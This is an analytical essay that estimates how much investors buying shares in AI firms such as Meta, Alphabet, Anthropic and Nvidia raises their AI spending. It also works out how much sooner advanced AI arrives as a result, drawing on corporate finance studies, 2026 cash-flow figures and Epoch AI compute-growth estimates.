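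Someone who bought Meta shares the week after Meta agreed a price with its banks was too late to affect what it would receive for the shares it was selling. If Meta sells 6% of itself only once in five years, the 6 cents averages 1.2 cents a year. If it also uses half of any price rise to sell fewer shares, the figure falls to 0.6 cents.

The company also has to spend the extra money on AI. A higher share price doesn't free up any of the $30 billion or so that Alphabet set aside for tax on employees' shares, because a 1% higher price also makes the tax bill 1% bigger. The other $55 billion or so is about 1.2% of Alphabet's value.

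### Borrowing

A company worth $4 trillion with $100 billion of debt is so unlikely to default that its lenders hardly care about a small change in its share price. Suppose a 10% rise lets it pay 0.05 percentage points less interest on $100 billion of new bonds. It saves $50 million a year, but its market value has grown by $400 billion. The yearly saving is about a hundredth of a cent per dollar of added market value.

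A higher share price has a larger effect if it persuades lenders to lend the company more. This is plausible for a company that rents out AI chips and owes about as much as its shares are worth. Even so, its lenders may care more about the chips and customer contracts that secure the loan than about the share price.

### Acquisitions and staff pay

In 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, agreed to buy the data-centre company Core Scientific for about $9 billion of its own shares. CoreWeave's share price then fell, reducing the offer's value, and Core Scientific's shareholders voted it down. A higher share price might have saved the deal, but buying an existing data centre just changes its owner. An acquisition adds to AI spending only if the new owner expands faster than the old one would have. If investors push up share prices across the sector, the company being bought also becomes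 more expensive.

Technology companies often promise a new employee shares worth a set amount, such as $400,000 over four years, and use the current price to calculate how many to grant. When the price rises, the company needs fewer shares to hire the next person, but it saves cash only if it would otherwise have paid a higher salary or bought back shares to offset the new ones. Existing employees become richer, which may persuade them to stay or let them retire. This effect probably matters most at AI laboratories, which compete for a small number of researchers and can't always match the cash a hyperscaler offers.

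### Managers who watch the price

Managers may believe that investors know something they don't. A rising price might then convince them that demand for AI will be strong and lead them to build more, even if the company never sells a share. A purchase that isn't based on such knowledge would have this effect only if managers mistook the price rise for news about their business. One person's order is too small to mislead anyone by itself, but it slightly changes a price that managers look at.

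In late October 2026, however, Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% after its quarterly results, their largest one-day fall since it listed, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Investors were worried about its spending, among other things. Alphabet's finance chief had said with the same results that capital expenditure would rise considerably in 2027, according to Arab48's *ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026).

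This doesn't show that Alphabet ignores its share price, because it announced the plan before the fall. The next forecast will be more informative, though probably not by much. The fall reduced Alphabet's market value by about half a trillion dollars. At a pass-through of 1 cent per dollar, Alphabet would cut its spending by $5 billion a year, which is half the width of its 2026 forecast range of $195 billion to $205 billion. An effect large enough to matter to a worried investor could therefore go undetected even after one of the largest falls in history.

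### Companies that need to sell shares

Economists have studied thousands of companies to see whether a higher share price leads to more investment. *When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) starts from a model in which a company with plenty of cash makes every worthwhile investment, regardless of its share price. If its shares become overpriced, it sells some and keeps the money. An equity-dependent company must sell new shares to pay for its marginal investment, so how much it invests depends more on its share price.

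Suppose such a company thinks its shares are worth 20% more than their price, and it can borrow 40% of the cost of a new data centre. For every dollar it spends, it must sell 60 cents of shares that it believes are worth 72 cents, which costs its existing owners 12 cents. It therefore builds only if each dollar creates at least $1.12 of value. If buyers push the price up until the shares are worth only 10% more than their price, the minimum falls to $1.06, and some more projects meet it.

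In the model, a further rise in the share price stops increasing spending once managers think the shares are fairly priced. A rise would therefore have almost no effect on spending at any AI company whose managers privately think investors have become too enthusiastic. But in practice, a company that has just sold $50 billion of new shares to build data centres would find it awkward to leave the money unspent.

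Baker and colleagues tested the idea on US companies outside finance between 1980 and 1999, with 52,101 yearly observations. They sorted the companies into five groups using an index of how much each one seemed to depend on selling shares. Companies scored higher if they had a lot of debt, and lower if they had large cash flows, cash balances or dividends. For each group, they estimated:

**capital expenditure ÷ assets = b × Q + c × (cash flow ÷ assets) + company effect + year effect**

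Q is the market value of the company's shares plus its debts and other liabilities, divided by the book value of its assets. The company effect allows for some companies always investing more than others, and the year effect allows for booms and recessions.

Because both capital expenditure and Q are divided by assets, b is also the extra yearly capital expenditure, in dollars, that goes with each extra dollar of market value. If a company has $10 billion of assets and its market value rises by $1 billion, its Q rises by 0.1. With a b of 0.033, its yearly capital expenditure rises by 0.33% of assets, or $33 million, which is 3.3 cents for each extra dollar of market value. The table shows the estimates for all five groups and similar estimates for the money the companies raised.

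| Dependence on selling shares | Extra capital expenditure per dollar of market value | Extra money from selling shares | Extra money from shares and debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.2 cents | 2.1 cents | 3.6 cents |
| Second | 1.8 cents | 5.1 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Third | 2.4 cents | 4.0 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Fourth | 3.2 cents | 5.6 cents | 10.4 cents |
| Highest | 3.3 cents | 6.4 cents | 13.6 cents |

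When their share prices rose, the most dependent companies raised about as much new debt as new equity. This supports DanielW's claim that money from shareholders attracts loans, at least when the company itself receives the money. Capital expenditure leaves out some AI spending, such as researchers' salaries. When Baker and colleagues added research and development, the response across the whole sample rose from 2.1 cents to 2.8 cents.

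A share price usually rises for a reason, and that reason can also lead a company to spend more. If a company invents a better chip, its shares go up and it builds a factory, but it would have built the factory even if investors hadn't noticed the invention. The figures in the table therefore mix the effect of the price with the effect of the news. The difference between the groups is better evidence of a price effect than the size of the responses, because it is harder to explain by good news alone why indebted companies that pay no dividends respond almost three times as strongly.

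To get closer to the effect of the price alone, Baker and colleagues looked at the shares' later returns. If enthusiastic buyers push a share above what the business is worth, it should do badly over the following years. Companies whose shares returned 10 percentage points less over the next three years had earlier invested an extra 0.04% of assets in the least dependent group and 0.07% in the most dependent. If a company's market value is about equal to its assets and its shares were 10% too expensive, this is 0.4 to 0.7 cents of extra investment per dollar of overpricing.

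These numbers are probably too low, because most of a share's return over three years is luck, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Baker and colleagues cite estimates implying that only 16% to 19% of the variation in returns is predictable. A simple correction multiplies the numbers by five or six, to roughly 2.5 to 3.7 cents. That is close to the original estimates for the more dependent companies, but the correction is crude. Companies whose shares later did badly may also have differed from the others in ways that made them invest more.

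Earlier economists had found weaker effects. Baker and colleagues quote Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, who concluded in 1990 that the stock market "may not be a complete sideshow, but nor is it very central" to investment.

The large AI companies also differ greatly from those in the sample, whose average Q was about 1.5. Nvidia's market value is many times its assets, and it owns no chip factories. If the 1.2-cent figure applied to Nvidia, a 10% rise in a market value of $5 trillion would lead to $6 billion a year of extra capital expenditure, about as much as Nvidia spent on its own buildings and equipment in one recent year. Baker and colleagues found that investment responds less to rises in Q when Q is already high, which is another reason to use lower figures for such companies.

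### How slowly companies change the returns they require

A company that already has enough money can still respond to a lower cost of capital by accepting projects with lower returns. Most large companies approve a project only if its expected yearly return meets a minimum, called the discount rate. In textbooks, this rate falls by one percentage point when the cost of capital falls by one percentage point.

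Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, checked whether real companies behave this way. Managers sometimes mention their discount rates and estimated costs of capital on quarterly calls with investors. Gormsen and Huber's team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021, and recorded these figures for about 2,500 companies in 20 countries.

When a company's estimate of its cost of capital changed, its discount rate on average didn't change within two years. After three to four years, it had moved by about 0.25 percentage points for each percentage point change in the estimate. Gormsen and Huber describe the relationship as close to one-to-one after more than ten years, although a chart in NBER's summary of the research, *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, shows about 0.6 after twelve years or more. Many managers said they deliberately kept the rate steady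 to avoid approving weak projects when capital is cheap. Companies that face little competition were the slowest to adjust.

Discount rates seem to affect investment once they change. A discount rate one percentage point higher was associated with net investment 0.8 percentage points lower the following year, as a share of the company's property and equipment.

These results give a second estimate of pass-through. Suppose the share price of a company worth $4 trillion, with $400 billion of property and equipment, rises by 1%, adding $40 billion to its market value. With the duration of 25 used earlier, its cost of capital falls by 0.04 percentage points. After three or four years its discount rate has fallen by 0.01 points, so it invests an extra 0.008% of $400 billion, or $32 million a year, which is 0.08 cents per dollar of added market value. The extra investment is about zero in the first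 two years, and it would be only 0.32 cents per dollar even if the discount rate fell by the full 0.04 points.

The true figure could be several times higher for hyperscalers, because they are adding equipment much faster than most companies in the study did. Someone who expects powerful AI within three years should still give this route very little weight. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2025) makes a related point about buying shares in green companies: the effect on investment depends on how each company sets its own cost of capital, which outsiders can't see and which has no agreed method.

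The gap between 0.08 cents and Baker and colleagues' 3.3 cents may arise because the two estimates describe different situations. A company that already has projects it wants to build, but not enough money, can start spending as soon as it sells the shares, without first lowering its discount rate.

### What companies do with cheaper money

Cheaper financing can also change the kind of project a company chooses. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, studied how companies' greenhouse gas emissions changed after financing became easier or harder between 2002 and 2020. They identified changes in financing from share returns, estimates of the cost of capital and signs of financial distress. They also used the returns of other companies in the same industry, which a single company's decisions should hardly affect.

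Among the fifth of companies with the highest emissions for their revenue, a 10% share return was followed by a fall in emissions of about 8 tons per $1 million of revenue the next year. Emissions in the cleanest fifth barely changed. Hartzmark and Shue argue that cleaner equipment costs a lot at first and pays off slowly, so companies short of money put it off. They measured emissions rather than investment, so their results don't give a figure for pass-through. But the results suggest that making money scarcer for a harmful company can make it worse in some respects, even if a large enough rise in its costs would eventually shrink it. An AI laboratory short of money might similarly cut safety research before it cuts the products that bring in revenue.

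The wind-farm developer Ørsted cancelled two large projects off New Jersey in 2023, and its head of US operations blamed rising interest rates. Data centres are expensive too, but AI chips become outdated much sooner than wind turbines do. If a company must recover $1 billion from its chips over five years, raising its cost of capital from 8% to 9% increases the amount it has to earn each year by 2.6%. For a wind farm that lasts 30 years, the increase is 9.6%. Spending on chips should therefore be less sensitive to the cost of capital than most infrastructure spending, although a data centre's buildings and power connections last longer than its chips.

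### How AI companies paid for their spending in 2026

The hyperscalers differ greatly in how much outside money they need. The table shows figures for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars, from Yicai and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, along with the full-year plans that Fitzgerald collected. Microsoft's capital expenditure includes some leased equipment, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

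| Company | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

Some of the shortfall has little to do with data centres. Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion if it had not paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter. Amazon's shortfall is harder to dismiss, as its free cash flow fell to −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, from about $14.8 billion a year earlier.

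The need for outside money may last for years. According to Yicai, the credit-rating agency S&P expects the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027, and thinks it may take until 2029 to recover.

SpaceX, which listed in June, has some of the most ambitious spending plans. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reported that it intends to invest $88.1 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. SpaceX is worth roughly $2 trillion, so funding even a third of the 2027 plan with new shares would mean selling shares worth nearly 5% of the company.

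OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, but investors in its private funding rounds may look at Anthropic's valuation when deciding how much to pay. Buying Anthropic shares could therefore slightly help OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

CoreWeave shows how hard it is to tell whether a lack of money limits an AI company's spending. It hoped to raise up to $2.7 billion in its 2025 IPO but raised only $1.5 billion because investor demand was too weak. It still borrowed billions of dollars afterwards. Later that year it cut its planned capital expenditure by more than a third, saying that a developer was late in finishing data centres.

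### Whether borrowing refutes the unlimited-cash argument

The 2026 figures make ashl's case against the unlimited-cash argument stronger than it was when the bond sales began. "Essentially unlimited cash" no longer reasonably describes Amazon or Meta. Even Microsoft, which still has money left over, has offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees to control its costs.

But a company can need loans without its share price having any effect on what it builds. A family that takes out a mortgage needs the bank's money, but would probably buy the same house if its savings were worth 1% less. Microsoft's 40-year bond yielded about one percentage point more than US government debt. The lenders who accepted that rate weren't close to refusing, and would probably have lent the same amount if Microsoft's shares had been slightly cheaper.

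For the share price to limit spending, a company must have projects it would start if money were a little cheaper or easier to get, and its share price must affect how cheaply or easily it gets money. For at least part of 2026, Microsoft didn't meet the first condition. It spent about $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity, and it lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion for the same reason. More cash wouldn't have prevented the shortfall. Advanced chips and electrical capacity are in short supply across the industry, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow*, so other hyperscalers probably face similar limits.

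A company desperate to build more could also stop its dividends and buybacks before looking for money elsewhere. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), relaying a Reuters analysis, reported that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle gave shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks during the first nine months of the year. Their capital expenditure exceeded their cash from operations by only $14 billion. As a group, they therefore needed about $65 billion from savings, lenders and new shareholders, and more than three quarters of it covered payments to existing shareholders.

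This comparison makes the group look better off than it is, because Microsoft made nearly all the buybacks and isn't the company short of money. Amazon hasn't repurchased shares since 2022 and pays no dividend. The five companies returned 9.3% of their operating cash to shareholders, down from 27.4% a year earlier, so most of this cushion is gone.

ashl's evidence therefore removes a good reason for thinking that pass-through is zero, but it says little about how large it is. The share sales are better evidence than the bonds, since a company that sells shares receives more or less money depending directly on the price. Alphabet and Meta would hardly have sold so many if borrowing had been just as attractive. Whether they would have built less at a slightly lower price, or sold a few more shares and carried on, is still unclear.

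### Chip companies

Nvidia's own capital expenditure is small for its size because TSMC owns the factories that make its processors. Nvidia can sell more only if TSMC makes more processors, memory companies make more memory, and customers have data centers with enough power to run them. It can help by ordering years ahead or paying suppliers in advance, but it has enough cash to do this at almost any plausible share price.

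TSMC and the memory makers spend heavily on factories, which take years to build and which they usually pay for out of profits. They also worry about having too many factories if demand falls. Memory makers cut their investment sharply when memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, and they may doubt that the current boom will last. They need to be confident of future orders, and a high share price helps only a little with that, much less than long contracts with customers do.

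Nvidia can also turn money into AI spending by investing it in customers such as Anthropic and Meta. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in an AI lab, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $300 million to make. Nvidia gets the $1 billion back as revenue, so before tax it has paid $300 million for $1 billion of the lab's shares. If the lab couldn't have raised the money elsewhere, this is a cheap way for Nvidia to create demand.

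When chips are scarce, though, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another buyer. The investment then mostly changes who gets them, which may still matter if the laboratory would use them to train more capable models than the other buyer would. Nvidia also pays for these investments from its profits, so a small investor who raises its share price doesn't give it more to invest unless Nvidia pays with its own shares.

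This could change if demand weakened. Nvidia would have chips that nobody else wanted, and its customers would find it harder to raise money. Its investments would then add more to total spending, but lower profits would leave it with less to invest.

### Pass-through by type of company

The table gives a rough estimate, for each type of company, of how many cents its yearly AI spending rises per dollar of added market value, averaged over the next few years. The estimate counts the company's own extra spending even if a chip shortage means that another company gets fewer chips.

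| Type of company | Working figure | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories and others raising large sums from shareholders, such as Anthropic and SpaceX | 3 | 0.5–8 |
| Companies that rent out AI chips | 3 | 0.5–8 |
| Hyperscalers that spend more than they bring in (Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) | 1 | 0.1–3 |
| Microsoft | 0.3 | 0.05–1 |
| TSMC and memory makers | 0.3 | 0.05–1 |
| Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | 0.1 | 0–0.5 |

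The 3-cent figure for laboratories and chip renters is close to Baker and colleagues' estimate for the most equity-dependent companies. Some of that estimate reflects good news rather than the share price, but laboratories and chip renters also spend far more relative to their value than most companies in the sample did. Anthropic's figure would be 6 cents in a year when it sold as many shares as in its IPO, and loans could raise that to 8. If Anthropic doesn't sell shares again for several years, its figure could be below 1 cent.

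For Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, the lower end is the 0.08 cents from Gormsen and Huber's results, rounded up. It would be about right if these companies can borrow as much as they like. The upper end would be right only if they behaved like the most dependent companies in Baker and colleagues' sample. The simple calculation for Meta's share sales gave 0.6 to 1.2 cents. Amazon has a much larger shortfall than Meta, but it probably belongs below Meta if it covers that shortfall with debt.

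Microsoft gets a lower figure because it still has cash left over and couldn't spend all it had planned. Nvidia's is lower still because it has more money than it can use on its own equipment. Its figure is above zero because a high share price helps Nvidia hire people and might make it more willing to take risks in financing customers.

With a price multiplier of 1 and a pass-through of 1 cent, buying $1 million of Meta shares adds about $10,000 a year to Meta's AI spending. Over five years, that is 5 cents for each dollar invested. The METR employee's guess, that half of the money reaches the build-out, is ten times as high. The employee was discussing Nvidia, for which the five-year figure is half a cent.

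## How much sooner extra spending brings advanced AI

On the working figures, buying $1 million of Meta shares leads Meta to spend about $10,000 more a year on AI. Whether that matters to a worried investor depends on the last factor in the chain, which is how much sooner advanced AI arrives per extra dollar spent. We can estimate this roughly from the size of the extra spending relative to what companies already spend, and from how fast their computing power is growing anyway.

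### The time-saved formula

AI developers use compute, the calculations that chips perform, to train models and run experiments. Suppose AI will gain some ability once a developer has a certain amount of compute, and its compute grows by a factor of g every year. A developer that spends a fraction p more than it otherwise would, and keeps doing so, has that much more compute at every date. It reaches the required amount earlier by:

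**years saved = ln(1 + p) ÷ ln(g)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If today's compute is C, then after t years the developer has C × g^t without the extra spending and (1 + p) × C × g^t with it. Growth alone would take ln(1 + p) ÷ ln(g) years to multiply compute by 1 + p, so the extra spending saves that much time. The time saved doesn't depend on the required amount of compute, which nobody knows.

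In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training compute at leading laboratories was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows by about 0.44% a day, so a developer that spends 1% more is 2.3 days ahead. A developer that spends 10% more is 22 days ahead, and one that spends twice as much is about five months ahead.

Other measures of compute grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

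| What grows | Growth per year (g) | Time saved by 1% more | Time saved by 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training leading models | 5 | 2.3 days | 22 days |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4 | 2.6 days | 25 days |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3 | 3.3 days | 32 days |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5 | 4.0 days | 38 days |

Extra money saves more time when growth is slow, because growth alone would have taken longer to supply the same compute.

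Developers also find better algorithms, which let them get more out of each calculation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that these improvements are equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much compute each year. If algorithms improve at that pace regardless of spending, "effective" compute grows 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 times a year, and 1% more spending saves only 1.3 days. The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, which would put the saving between 1.6 and 0.7 days.

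But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute. Suppose every doubling of compute eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute then grows 25-fold a year, but 1% more spending also raises it by about 2%. These two effects cancel, so the extra spending again brings advanced AI 2.3 days sooner. They also cancel in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, however strongly it links algorithmic progress to experiments. If progress also depends on researchers' labour, and the extra spending buys only chips, their figures for OpenAI imply that advanced AI arrives about two days sooner. So algorithmic progress greatly reduces the effect of extra spending only if it mostly doesn't depend on compute.

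### Time saved per dollar

The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, the middle of the range that Fitzgerald collected. An extra $1 million a year is one part in 730,000 of that. If compute grows fivefold a year, the extra spending brings a compute milestone forward by about 27 seconds. This is an illustration of scale, not a forecast, and several inputs could reasonably be different.

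The $730 billion buys computers for customers all over the world, so it arguably corresponds better to growth in the world's compute than to growth in the largest training runs. If the world's compute grows 2.5 to 3 times a year, the time saved is 39 to 47 seconds. But the $730 billion covers only four companies. Epoch AI expects total AI capital expenditure to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and dividing by $1 trillion instead gives 29 to 34 seconds.

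A fixed sum also matters less each year as the industry grows. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. At that level of spending, the 27 seconds would shrink to 17. If spending kept growing by 70% a year, $1 million's share of it would fall to a fifth of its original size after three years. The formula assumes p stays the same, so the investor would have to cause more extra spending every year to keep the full saving.

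The extra compute also takes time to build up. If new purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the computing power in use is less than a year old. A company that starts spending 1% more today therefore has about 0.6% more compute after one year and 0.84% more after two. For a milestone only a year away, this gradual build-up reduces the time saved by two fifths, even if the chips arrive on the day the company pays for them.

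### Money that doesn't reach frontier research

Much of this spending has little to do with building more capable AI. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they use part of that compute to answer customers' requests. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running them for customers, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI.

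The 27-second estimate need not be reduced just because only part of the spending supports frontier research. Suppose 30% of the $730 billion, or $219 billion, goes to that research. If $300,000 of an extra $1 million does too, it is still one part in 730,000 of the research total, so the time saved is unchanged. The time saved changes only if companies divide the extra money differently from the rest. It would be 9 seconds if only 10% of the extra money reached frontier research, and 90 seconds if all of it did.

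A single laboratory's schedule is even more sensitive to extra spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending was growing fourfold a year. At that rate of about $40 billion a year, an extra $1 million brings Anthropic's own milestones forward by about nine and a half minutes. This changes when a milestone is first reached by any company only if Anthropic is the first to reach it. If the chance of that is one half, the milestone comes a little under five minutes sooner on average.

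Epoch AI compared several companies and found that final training runs use a small part of their research compute. A lab that raised slightly less money than it hoped could therefore protect its final training run by cancelling some experiments. It would probably then have fewer new ideas to put into its next model.

### Shortages of chips, power and data centres

If factories can't make any more chips this year, a company that spends more can only push up the price or take chips from someone else. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first part of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described demand for AI models' output as growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the scarcest inputs in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor.

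How much of the extra money turns into chips depends on how much manufacturers increase production when prices rise. Suppose they make 0.25% more chips for every 1% rise in price. If buyers spend 1% more in total, the price rises by about 0.8% and the number of chips by only 0.2%, so advanced AI arrives about 5 seconds sooner instead of 27. If manufacturers make 1% more chips for every 1% rise in price, half of the extra money goes into higher prices and advanced AI arrives about 13 seconds sooner.

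Some evidence suggests that chip supply isn't close to fixed. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. But most of that increase must have followed from orders and factory plans made long before, so it doesn't show that extra money in July produced extra chips in September. Higher prices give chip and memory makers larger profits, which they may use to expand, so the eventual effect could be larger than the immediate one.

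Even with a fixed supply of chips, money can speed up frontier AI by changing who gets them. If Anthropic outbids a company that wanted to improve its product recommendations, more compute goes to AI research. If Anthropic outbids OpenAI, a milestone could arrive hardly any sooner, or even later if OpenAI was ahead. The leading laboratories had less than half of the world's compute, so they could still take much more from other users. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow quickly only if the whole industry did.

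Building data centres and chip factories takes longer than buying chips. Epoch AI estimated that a developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years to build an ordinary data centre and two to three to build a very large one or its power plant. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building an advanced one from scratch takes four to five. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2028 can therefore almost ignore money that would pay for a new chip factory in 2031.

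Political limits can matter more than money. After the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November 2026, investors worried about tougher rules on data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the computing capacity expected to open in the US in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If a state stops issuing permits, a company can't use an extra $1 million to build there. It might build in another state or country, or pay more for space in a data centre that already has permission.

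### Models in which compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues studied how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do a software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate.

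In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency depends on experiments, which also need compute. Because both factors depend on compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When they added human researchers to the model, whose numbers might keep growing anyway, the time horizon's growth rate fell by about 45% instead of 50%.

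They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, although it began to level off at the highest amounts of compute. They don't regard this as decisive, partly because the test covers only two families and because they estimated many of the time horizons from other tests instead of measuring them directly.

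They then used OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, under which its compute would stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. AI would then succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. When the researchers allowed for the levelling off, even week-long tasks were delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

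These delays come from a lasting change in growth far larger than any a shareholder could cause. But slower growth also increases the effect of extra spending. If compute grew by only 50% a year after 2028, 1% more of it would bring a milestone forward by nine days instead of 2.3. An investor who expects powerful AI only after a slowdown should therefore expect each percentage point of extra spending to bring it forward by more, as long as the extra lasts until then.

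Epoch AI predicted a slowdown for a different reason. Investors usually want to see what one data centre earns before they pay for another ten times as large, and each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and at 2.2-fold growth a year it would have had $1 trillion worth around 2030. Epoch expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035. The slowdown hadn't begun by 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025.

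The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which software progress can continue without more chips. In one of its members' forecasts, AI can take over all the coding at an AI company in 2030. Another forecaster ran the model with no growth in compute after the start of 2027, and the date moved to 2039. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2029 instead, the delay was only about a year, because most of the necessary compute and software already existed by then. By contrast, Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions imply that progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing.

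A separate analysis with the AI Futures model found that, after AI has taken over coding, a company with a tenth of the compute would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for small changes, 1% more compute makes progress about 0.8% faster, so a stage that would have lasted a year ends about three days sooner. This is close to the simple formula's answer, which is reassuring because the two methods have little in common. However, a result for a 90% cut may not apply to a 1% rise.

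### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI starts improving itself, even a few seconds' head start could grow into a larger lead in ability, but the time saved would stay the same. For example, two developers might follow exactly the same path, with one 2.3 days ahead. Once AI makes research ten times faster, the leader is ahead by what used to be 23 days of progress, but the other developer still reaches every later milestone 2.3 days after the leader. The wider gap in ability could matter a great deal to the companies or to a government trying to react.

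The time saved could grow if self-improving AI makes better use of extra compute than people do. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. As AI does more of the research, money for chips also buys something like extra researchers. But if AI finds much better algorithms without needing more experiments, progress would depend less on spending, and an extra dollar would save less time. Whitfill and colleagues assume this kind of software-only acceleration doesn't happen, so their results are no guide to how likely it is.

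For now, a reasonable working estimate is still that each $1 million of lasting extra yearly spending brings advanced AI 27 seconds sooner. The plausible range is about 3 seconds to 5 minutes. The effect would be about 3 seconds if shortages caused nine tenths of the money to go to higher prices, and about 5 minutes if the money went straight to a laboratory with about a 50% chance of reaching the milestone first.

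### What a crash would do

A crash in AI shares would set off the same chain of effects in reverse, on a scale large enough that people have tried to predict the results. Benjamin Todd argued in a 2024 article that a crash could modestly lengthen AI timelines, mainly because start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money. He guessed that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his estimate of when AI will transform the economy.

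That is much more than the formula gives. Even if companies permanently halved their AI spending, the delay would be about five months with fivefold growth and nine months with 2.5-fold growth. Halving share prices should reduce spending by less than half. If AI companies lost $10 trillion of market value and cut yearly spending by 1 cent for each dollar lost, they would spend $100 billion less a year, about 14% of the hyperscalers' 2026 total. The delay would be one to two months.

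Todd's figure may still be sensible, because share prices might halve for reasons that also point to slower AI progress. If AI systems have stopped improving or customers don't want to pay for them, we should expect powerful AI later, even if no company cuts its budget. An investor who sells shares for ethical reasons causes neither of these problems and can only affect companies' funding. A crash could also stop spending from growing instead of lowering it once, which would cause a longer delay than the formula gives.

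One of Todd's readers similarly argued that AI progress depends on investment rising every year and on more people joining the field, so a burst bubble might slow it much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in spending would slow AI a lot, but replied that share prices could crash without spending falling much, since the hyperscalers' other businesses bring in steady revenue. Companies had also already paid for much of the next few years' growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect. The reader found this persuasive.

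Todd admitted that his argument about the hyperscalers had weakened because they had begun to borrow more. Together, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could still just about pay for their current spending without raising money from investors, but they couldn't keep increasing it as quickly. Their operations brought in $498 billion in the first nine months of 2026, only $1.3 billion more than they invested, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news article. A year earlier they had $144.3 billion left over.

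Bank of America estimated a cash shortfall of about $163 billion for 2027. If outside money disappeared and the companies cut spending by that amount, they would spend 14% less than planned. This assumes their operations bring in about $1 trillion. If operations brought in only about $664 billion, the 2026 pace, the cut would be 43%. With 2.5-fold annual growth and the same percentage gap every year, these cuts would delay a compute milestone by about two months and seven months, respectively.

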